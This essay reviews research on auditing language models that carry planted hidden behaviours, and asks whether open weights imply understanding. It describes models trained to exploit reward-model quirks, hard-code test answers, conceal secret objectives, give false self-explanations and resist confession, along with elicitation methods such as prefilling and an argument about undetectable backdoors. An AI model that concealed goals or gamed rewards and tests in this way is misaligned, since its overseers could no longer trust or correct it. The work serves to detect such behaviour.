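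Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

1. The model read synthetic documents that describe 52 quirks of reward models.
2. It learned to exploit the quirks, first from example answers and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers held back five quirks, so the model had read about these but never practised them. If it exploits them anyway, it has probably learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
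3. It learned to resist attempts to make it reveal the aim.

Success by three teams out of four is a good result, but it doesn't measure how much auditors can learn from the weights alone. The documents from the first stage describe the quirks outright, so an investigator who can search them could find the answer without using interpretability methods. Even the sparse autoencoder in Marks and colleagues' interpretability audit was trained partly on those documents. Someone who audits a downloaded Llama or Qwen model has the weights but not the training data.

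Two methods that use only text also revealed something. One, called user persona sampling, gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may have learned secrecy only for its role as the assistant. This produced information about the quirks in 1.2% of samples. The other asks the model to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, and it worked in 11.4% of samples. These rates are more useful than they look, because an investigator can draw many samples. If each one reveals something with probability r, and the samples are independent, then

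chance of at least one revelation in n samples = 1 − (1 − r)^n

At 1.2%, 100 samples give a 70% chance. At 11.4%, ten samples are enough for the same chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model exploited both the practised and the held-back quirks. It was also harder to extract a confession from than the original, revealing almost nothing in 100 automated attempts, and both sampling methods failed.

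The researchers then looked inside the model with an ordinary Llama autoencoder that hadn't been trained on the documents. One of the 20 most active features was active when the model slipped in population figures, needless decimal places, film recommendations or encouragement to vote. The result is encouraging, but the test wasn't blind. The researchers knew what they were looking for and ranked the features on prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama, the feature is active mainly for chemistry and other technical text, so a standard description of it might have misled an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the model's aim.

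Because the model and data are public, others can continue the work. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up, found that training had created some of the features associated with concealment, while others reflected language patterns already in the original Llama.

### Looking inside compared with asking

With only one model, researchers can't tell which tools work in general. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned six open models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

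- Three versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without saying it.
- Two more versions of Gemma 2 9B answer as if the user were a woman, or a man.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, which is hidden in the prompt in an encoding called Base64.

The investigators were smaller language models that knew what kind of secret to look for. When the researchers demanded the secret directly, the best methods were user persona sampling and prefilling, neither of which needs access to the model's internals. In prefilling, the researcher starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on the user's gender, which a guess gets right half the time. Neither did well on the secret word, because training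 had strongly suppressed that exact word in English. Asking for it in another language worked better.

Cywiński and colleagues also gave the investigators information from inside the models. The logit lens applies a model's last step to an activation from a middle layer, to show which tokens the model already favours there. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers ranked features by

score = average activation × log(1 / share of text on which the feature is active)

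The second factor is 0.7 for a feature that is active half the time and 9.2 for one that is active once in 10,000 tokens, so rare features rank near the top of the list.

Both tools generally worked better than reading only the prompt and the answer, but not as well as prefilling. The same information from the models before fine-tuning mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the planted secret. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the tools do worse on direct demands because a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, which leaves nothing in the activations to read.

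AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained four models to have each behaviour, two on sample conversations and two on documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stricter one that also penalises confessions.

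The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and it usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and any correct guess counted as success. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each target model with each of 13 set-ups, or 11,648 in total.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
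| Chat, plus user persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus one of these three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that used internals were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), an oracle reveals the secret word of a model that was trained never to say it.

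None of the five tools matched the three best text-based tools overall, and how much they helped depended heavily on how the target model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had been trained on documents and then trained not to confess using the milder method. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and then given the same milder training. After the stricter training, they reduced success by about 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

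The text-based tools had the same weakness. Having the model continue raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because these models readily write more documents of the same kind. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations using the stricter method, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Overall averages also hide large differences between behaviours. In one model sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, the autoencoder in 8 and activation oracles in 14, but prefilling with a helper found it in 15. No internal tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, while user persona sampling with a helper exposed one of them in 15 of 16 runs and another in 14.

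A tool can score low even when it reveals useful information. One planted behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. Steering for honesty did more harm, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might therefore get more out of the internal tools.

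"Asking" in these tests includes methods that a normal chat window doesn't allow, such as having the model complete a half-written user message, which Cywiński and colleagues describe as a non-standard form of access. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this, but users of a closed model can do it only if the provider permits it. Open weights were therefore useful even for methods that ignored activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game with human teams in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

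AuditBench's models are public, and so are versions based on Qwen 3 14B. *WaXup* (2026) uses the Qwen versions to test a method for putting hidden behaviours into words.

### When a model's own explanation is false

Questioning works best when a model's account of itself is true. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that account is false or missing. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each model followed a random rule that depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

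Investigators saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in new cases. This is a stricter test than naming a behaviour, because a vague description isn't enough. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information in addition to ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
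| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a method based on gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanation was true, asking the model for it worked best. When it was false or missing, gradients helped modestly, by about 3 to 5 points, and no other internal tool helped reliably. The autoencoders and the circuit-tracing transcoders came from Gemma Scope, so the poor results apply to tools that many researchers use.

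Zhong and colleagues offer a convincing reason. An autoencoder or the logit lens mostly shows which facts are in the prompt, and all ten are there whether or not the model uses them. Gradients reflect how much each fact affects the model's decision. Gradients scored above 0.79 at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant facts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while autoencoders scored about 0.5.

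The models were small and the facts clearly labelled, yet most tools failed. This is more worrying because Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to read

The main objection to all these tests is that planting a behaviour may leave marks that a naturally acquired one would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this with 33 model organisms built on seven open models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

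δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The differences reflected the planted behaviour even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ corresponded to words such as "culinary". Adding δ to a model's activations also made the model produce text like its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a physicist.

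An investigator with this information and five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models. An investigator that could only ask questions did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The investigator with the information also identified specific details in 30% of the models, compared with 1% for questions alone. Some of the models had emergent misalignment.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by keeping the idea of cakes active all the time. To test this, they reset the activations along δ to their original values, which made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text. Training a model for general conversation left few or no traces of this kind. A tool that succeeds in an auditing game may therefore be detecting a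 flaw in how the organisers planted the behaviour.

This had already affected one of the comparisons above. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. That made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

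Minder and colleagues also recommend mixing unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, their investigators could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning. However, the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

The objection doesn't explain why internal tools did worse in AuditBench. Its models were narrowly fine-tuned too, so any leftover traces should have made those tools look better. But none of the five tools compared a model with its original version, the method that worked so well for Minder and colleagues. That comparison requires an earlier copy of the same model, which an auditor can get for a modified Llama but not for a model whose developer has published only the final version.

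Poor training can also make tools that examine a model's internals look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 19 versions of a small OLMo-2 model with planted quirks. The logit lens revealed more in versions that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that lost knowledge caused the difference, but results from a damaged model may not apply to a working product.

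They also disagree with Minder and colleagues about the remedy. In all six of their comparisons, mixing in chat data made a model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's, and their models had almost no readable traces to remove in the first place. They recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

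In one example, q = 0.8 left the planted behaviour about as frequent as before and brought the model closer to the original in other respects.

Wang and colleagues then audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three of their internal tools helped reveal the racial bias, but steering made investigators worse at finding an age bias. Whether internal tools help seems to depend on the behaviour as well as the training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally, which auditors most need to find.

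### Access for auditors without publication

Even if internal tools often add little, auditors need internal access, as Casper and colleagues argued in 2024. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw, and a model's explanations of its own decisions are often unfaithful. With internal access, an auditor can also alter activations directly to look for failures that a search through prompts would probably miss.

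The later experiments support part of this argument. An auditor with the weights can still question the model, so full access never reduces the auditor's options. In Pando, gradients helped when explanations were absent or false, which is the case Casper and colleagues worried about. But the results don't show that using internal tools makes an audit thorough. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, and the synthetic documents in Marks and colleagues' game show how revealing such material can be.

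*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* starts instead with the minimum access any audit needs, which is the ability to query the system. It notes that this carries fewer risks than stronger access and asks which situations call for more. The two positions are compatible, since neither holds that queries are always enough.

Giving auditors internal access doesn't require publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

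- **Technical.** A research interface could give auditors the "de facto white-box" access described earlier, or they could develop tests on a mock model and have them run on the real one. Some requests could still leak the weights, because certain combinations of internal numbers make it possible to reconstruct them. Developers would therefore need a way to object, and someone would have to settle the dispute.
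- **Physical.** Auditors could work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.
- **Legal.** Contracts could impose confidentiality and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

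With such access, an auditor could use every internal tool in AuditBench on a closed model. Other researchers would still need the developer's permission to check the result. Developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see unless the law requires more. In 2025, when Cywiński and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of unreleased models generally still had no access to internals.

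## Whether access to weights implies understanding

Auditors can have a model's complete weights and still miss a behaviour that someone planted in it. Anyone who says that an open model is therefore an understood one relies on six claims:

1. The weights are public.
2. Someone capable has examined them.
3. The resulting explanation is correct.
4. The explanation predicts what the model will do with new inputs.
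5. It covers the behaviours people rely on.
6. It still holds after someone fine-tunes the model or the developer releases a new version.

Publishing a model's weights establishes only the first claim, though it gives outsiders a chance to establish the other five. Even the first can stop being true. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a developer may update or withdraw an open model, so they advise researchers to record the download date and keep a copy. The claims also depend on each other. If each of the last five had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

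### The comparison with source code

The most familiar argument for trusting open models comes from open-source software. Casado used it in 2023, and the 2026 letter used a more cautious version. Anyone can read the source code of an open program, and reviewers differ in their skills and interests, so one may catch a flaw that another misses. If each of n reviewers independently finds a flaw with probability r, at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n, as with the repeated samples in the auditing games. If r is 1%, 300 reviewers together have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. The argument is strong when r is high enough, as it often is in software, because programmers can read code.

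Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, compares language models with the Linux kernel, the open-source core of many operating systems. If the kernel reliably does something odd, the people who work on its code can usually explain why, often within minutes. An aircraft's designers could probably also work out fairly quickly why it pitches left in unusually low air pressure. But if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, Byrnes thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana".

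Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's article, doubted the estimate of decades. He expected researchers to have a rigorous theory and tools for such questions in less than ten years, unless developers switched to entirely different architectures. Later research supports some of his optimism, since attribution graphs now give at least a preliminary answer to an apple-or-banana question for a single prompt.

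So the chance that any one reviewer finds the flaw is probably much lower for weights than for code. If it were 0.01%, 300 independent reviewers would have only a 3% chance of finding it. Reviewers of weights also don't always work independently. Many use the same published autoencoders, so one fault in those tools can mislead everyone who uses them, as the shared random seed in Gemma Scope may have done.

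An open model may also have few reviewers or none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. CSET's sample of highly cited papers included only about 70 that examined an open model's internals, and those covered eight popular model families. Many of the 200,000 are probably variants of a few well-known models, so research on the originals may partly apply to them. Still, it is safe to assume that nobody has closely examined most of the 200,000.

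The argument from many reviewers is partly right, because open weights help people correct an explanation once someone has proposed one. With weights to test on, outsiders showed that the faithfulness of GPT-2's name-completion circuit depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model, and that autoencoders get good scores even on random networks. These reviewers mostly found faults in other people's explanations and tools rather than in the models.

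### Networks as "white boxes"

A different argument starts from what people can do with weights without reading them as code. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, called neural networks "white boxes". (She later co-wrote the study in which two autoencoders learned different features from the same data.)

Belrose contrasts neural networks with human brains. A brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and nobody can observe most of what they do. Scanners measure coarse signals such as blood flow, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Parents therefore have to shape their children from outside, by example, reward and punishment. But people have "full read-write access" to everything inside a neural network.

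They can also calculate the gradient of the model's error L for every weight. Training software uses these gradients to adjust each weight w:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Suppose a model had a single weight w and its error were (w − 3)². At w = 5, the error and the gradient are both 4. With η = 0.1, the new weight is 4.6 and the error falls to 2.56. Training repeats this step many times, for billions of weights at once, and it works for any error that a researcher can express in a suitable formula.

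Belrose argues that a model can hardly hide anything from this process, because everything inside it enters the calculation. If a model were secretly planning to kill its user, she writes, training would almost surely make that less likely, because the plan would not improve the ratings people give the model's answers and training tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well. She and Quintin Pope developed the argument later that year in the essay "AI is easy to control", where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

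In the example with one weight, nobody had to know what w represented. The white-box argument is about controlling a model, and control of this kind doesn't require an explanation of how the model works. Belrose's reply under Byrnes's article fits this reading, since she wrote that her arguments hold "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization", whatever type of AI it is applied to. Someone could accept this and still believe that nobody understands any large model.

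The argument also does not favour open models in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic can read and edit the weights of their closed models, and they also train them with gradients. Publishing the weights lets outsiders do the same.

The choice of L is a weak point in the argument, even as an argument about control. Sam Marks, who later led Anthropic's work on auditing models with hidden objectives, agreed in another comment that white-box access is an advantage, but he worried that what looks good to human evaluators can differ from what they actually want. If evaluators give full marks to an answer with a subtle mistake, the calculation does nothing to correct the mistake. A capable model might even learn to make mistakes that raise its marks. The blind tests offer some support for this worry, since ordinary training methods taught the models to conceal their behaviour when the organisers rewarded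 concealment. However, these tests don't show how often a model would learn to conceal something when nobody intended to teach it that.

Critics also compare weights to a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Someone with the file can read or change any bit, run the program one instruction at a time, and use other software to reconstruct part of the source code. Even so, few programmers would call a huge, unfamiliar program transparent, because they would still need a long time to work out what it does and why.

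The comparison is imperfect because a neural network, unlike a compiled program, can be improved by adjusting all its weights slightly in the right direction. A few thousand examples are often enough to teach a language model a new task. Defenders of the white-box argument can fairly say that this makes networks much easier to shape, but people can shape a network without understanding it, just as a guitarist can get the sound she wants by turning an amplifier's knobs without knowing anything about the circuit inside.

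Byrnes would prefer people to stop using "black box" and "white box", since different fields use the terms differently. He instead proposes two statements that both sides could accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and calculate gradients, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. The second is that explaining a single answer might still take decades. The first statement is about access and the second is about understanding, so both can be true of the same model.

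### Several explanations for one network

Even if capable people examine the weights and find an explanation that passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

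There are several ways to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. One is to check that at least one of them is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

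The first method uses the third and fourth columns, and the second uses the fifth and sixth. Both always give the right output, but they imply different steps between input and output.

Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit first and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible part of the XOR network on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logical operation, such as "A and B", that was consistent with its activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

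Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values inside the network. To test a match, they make the same change to an intermediate value in the algorithm and to the matching activation in the network. Suppose inputs A and B are both 1, so "A and B" is 1 and the output is 0. The researchers replace that intermediate value with 0, its value when only A is 1, and the algorithm's output becomes 1. They then patch the activation that supposedly represents "A and B" in the network and check whether the network's output also becomes 1. The score is the share of such changes for which the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way but found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

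Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits. Teaching one network several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

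These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where the network carries it out. XOR also has only four possible pairs of inputs, apart from some random noise, so very little behaviour could rule out a wrong explanation. A language model accepts a huge variety of prompts, and many explanations that work for one set fail on another. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at larger scale has to show why. A hint of the problem already appears in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit matched the model's score more closely than the circuit they preferred.

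One response is that an explanation only has to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use both. Two explanations of a model could coexist in the same way if they always made the same predictions. But if they make different predictions for an untested prompt, at least one prediction is wrong, and the tests so far can't show which. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation either.

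The search for explanations also assumes that they exist. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for the hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. They also propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", a conjecture that they say must hold for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. If it is false for some behaviour, publishing the weights would not produce an explanation, however many people looked for one.

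A second theoretical result concerns deliberately hidden flaws. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that, for certain learning algorithms and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a flaw that nobody could feasibly detect, even with the full weights and training data. For such a flaw, r in the formula for reviewers is practically zero, so adding reviewers doesn't help. A model is therefore not guaranteed to be safe just because anyone can inspect it and nobody has found a problem, though the result is no reason to think that anyone has sabotaged a particular open model.

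### After fine-tuning or a new version

A downloaded model's weights are fixed, so an explanation of the model can't go out of date as long as people keep using those weights. But publishing the weights makes it easy for anyone to create new versions, and an explanation of the original may not apply to these versions.

Michaelov and colleagues warn that even training a model on more data from similar sources can change its internal state abruptly and unpredictably. Fine-tuning can do the same to its behaviour. Özcan and colleagues describe a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards during fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often didn't reveal it. Even if researchers had correctly explained how an open model refuses dangerous requests, a company could fine-tune it to answer customers' questions, damage that mechanism without noticing, and still cite the research as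 evidence that its product is safe.

Some findings about a model still hold after further training. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked fairly well on its chat version, and the method that a Pythia model used to complete names stayed stable during training while individual heads changed roles. Researchers have to test an explanation again to know whether it still holds, and they need the new weights to do so. Companies that fine-tune an open model often keep those weights private and sell access through an interface, so outsiders don't have the weights of the model that people use.

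Byrnes raises a further problem for understanding future systems. Today's language models keep the same weights while they work through a problem, whereas people learn as they think. If an AI system updated its own weights as it worked, he writes, earlier experiments on it would be open to question as soon as it "reads the morning newspaper". Belrose replies that researchers could let the system learn in various environments as part of their experiments. That would help them find out how it tends to change, but an explanation of any one version would go out of date much sooner.

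### GPT-2 small and Kimi K3

How many of the six claims can be made about a model depends much more on the research done on it than on the release of its weights. GPT-2 small has been public since 2019 and is one of the most studied language models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 about a week before the industry's open letter of July 24, 2026, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026).

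| Claim | GPT-2 small | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are public | Yes | Yes |
| Someone capable has examined them | Yes, many groups | Not established |
| An explanation is correct | Partly, for choosing between two names | Not established |
| It predicts behaviour on new inputs | Partly | Not established |
| It covers the behaviours people rely on | No | Almost certainly not |
| It holds for other versions | Doubtful even for GPT-2 medium | Not established |

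"Not established" means that there may be good evidence somewhere, but the release itself doesn't supply it.

Researchers have a detailed account of which attention heads in GPT-2 small produce one narrow behaviour, choosing between two names. They used it to predict correctly that repeating the second name would cause more errors, but the model did much better on such sentences than the account, taken literally, implies.

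Most of what people know about the model still comes from testing its behaviour, including that it tends to predict a name at all in these sentences. Nobody has a comparable account of how it chooses the subject, facts and style of a whole paragraph.

Seven years of public access to GPT-2 small have not been enough by themselves to produce a full explanation of it, though this doesn't prove that one is impossible. Researchers mostly use the model to try out methods because it takes little compute to run, and few people depend on its output, so there has been little reason to explain all of it.

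The published information about Kimi K3 is about its performance. Shepard reports that Moonshot said K3 rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a developer's claim about its own product, and it doesn't explain how K3 works inside.

Shepard mentions no study of K3's internals and no government evaluation, but this is weak evidence that none exist, since his article is about an industry letter and appeared only a week after the model. Researchers may well have begun to examine K3, and some of their methods need little adaptation for a new model. Findings about earlier models are harder to transfer. For example, researchers can't use a list of attention heads that perform a function in GPT-2 small to identify which parts of K3 perform it, if any do.

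Larger open models are harder to understand. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded open text generators in July 2025, some had about 400 times as many parameters as others. They argue that because these models differ in abilities and risks, policymakers should not treat them as one category. Openness is also too broad a category for judging whether a model is understood. GPT-2 small and Kimi K3 are both open, but research on the first is poor evidence that anyone understands the second.

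A government evaluation of K3 would add to what people know about its behaviour. Officials could measure how much it helps with a cyberattack, or how easily users can get around its safety training. For a government deciding whether to restrict the model, those results might matter more than identifying a circuit inside it. But they would apply to the version officials tested, and anyone who has downloaded K3 can modify it.
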